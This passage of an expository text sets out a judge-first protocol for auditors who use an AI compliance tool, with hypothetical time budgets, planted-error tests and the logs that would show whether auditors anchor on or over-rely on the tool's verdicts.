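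2. **Decide what would count as evidence.** For each high-stakes requirement, the auditor writes down what the records would have to show. For logging, that includes which version of the model produced each ranking.
3. **Judge first, twice.** The auditor opens raw records and enters a verdict, reasons and a level of confidence in a blank form. A second auditor does the same without seeing the first verdict or the tool's.
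4. **Reveal the tool's output.** Both auditors check its main claims against the records. They explain their final verdict whether they change it or keep it, so neither choice saves effort.
5. **Use the tool first elsewhere.** For other requirements, auditors start from the tool's output. Where it carries over an old rating, the form includes Bonner and Majors' instruction to get the direction of any change right.
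6. **Sample the rest.** A random selection of the other requirements goes to an auditor who judges them before seeing the tool's output.
7. **Settle and question.** A third person resolves disagreements from the records. Before sign-off, a randomly chosen colleague questions the auditor about several verdicts, including some passes.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a similar sequence for accountants. The accountant records an estimate, its evidence and a confidence level before seeing any AI output, then answers questions about the AI's evidence and reasoning. The software rejects a record if the steps are out of order, and the accountant can withhold a conclusion when important evidence is missing. The software can confirm that the accountant entered an estimate first, but not that they thought about it. Huang, Xiao and Wang acknowledge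 that compulsory checks can become mechanical, and they have not tested the protocol on people.

A hypothetical audit of 200 requirements illustrates the extra time needed. Suppose that judging a requirement from the raw records takes an hour and reviewing the tool's output takes ten minutes. Twenty of the requirements are high-stakes, and 30 of the others go into the random sample.

| Work | Hours |
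|---|---|
| Two blind readings of 20 high-stakes requirements | 40 |
| One judge-first reading of 30 sampled requirements | 30 |
| Tool-first review of the other 150 | 25 |
| Total | 95 |

Reviewing the tool's output for all 200 requirements would take about 33 hours, and judging them all once from the records would take 200 hours. The 95-hour total excludes time to compare verdicts with the tool's, settle disagreements and question the auditor. If five of the 180 lower-stakes requirements had false passes, the sample would have about a 60% chance of including at least one.

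The team could reasonably make the random sample larger and do fewer high-stakes readings. Fogliato and colleagues found very little anchoring on findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal, so professionals may already resist the tool where the danger is obvious and anchor more on requirements that look routine. The random sample is also the main protection if the team puts an important requirement in the wrong group.

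### What the logs would show

A firm needs records of how auditors work to find out whether any of this helps. Four kinds are easy to collect:

- the verdict and confidence before and after the auditor sees the tool's output
- the time spent on each requirement
- the raw records the auditor opened
- every override of the tool, with the reason

Kekatos and colleagues proposed some similar measurements for users of compliance platforms. The paired verdicts are the most valuable of the four because they show whether an auditor agreed with the tool from the start or changed their verdict to match it. The simple agreement measures that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticises don't show this.

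Switching to the AI's answer is not necessarily bad, however. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people switch, and separately how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. Suppose a firm's auditors initially disagree with the tool on 80 requirements, and a third person later determines who was right.

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements | 50 | 30 |
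| Auditor switched to the tool's verdict | 45 | 15 |

The auditors switched to the tool's verdict in 60 of the 80 cases (75%), but that rate doesn't show how often switching was right. They accepted 90% of the tool's valid corrections but also gave up half of their own correct verdicts. This firm should work on how auditors respond when the tool is wrong, for instance by making them reopen the records before they switch. If they had kept nearly all their first verdicts, including the wrong ones, the firm would need to address algorithm aversion instead.

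The other logs are easier to misread. A long time on a page may mean that the auditor read carefully or took a break. A low override rate may mean that the tool is accurate, and a target for overrides would only encourage auditors to dispute trivial points. Some combinations of logs give clearer evidence. If an auditor enters "adequate" in the judge-first form within seconds and opens no records, the step has become a formality, whatever the final verdict.

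The logs don't reveal problems that both the auditor and the tool missed, so the firm also needs the planted errors and the blind sample. It could randomly assign requirements with planted errors to be judged either before or after the auditor sees the tool's output, then compare the share of errors caught in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, it would need about 95 planted errors in each group. Few firms could manage that in a year, but several could pool their results, and tool vendors already have the software to record them.
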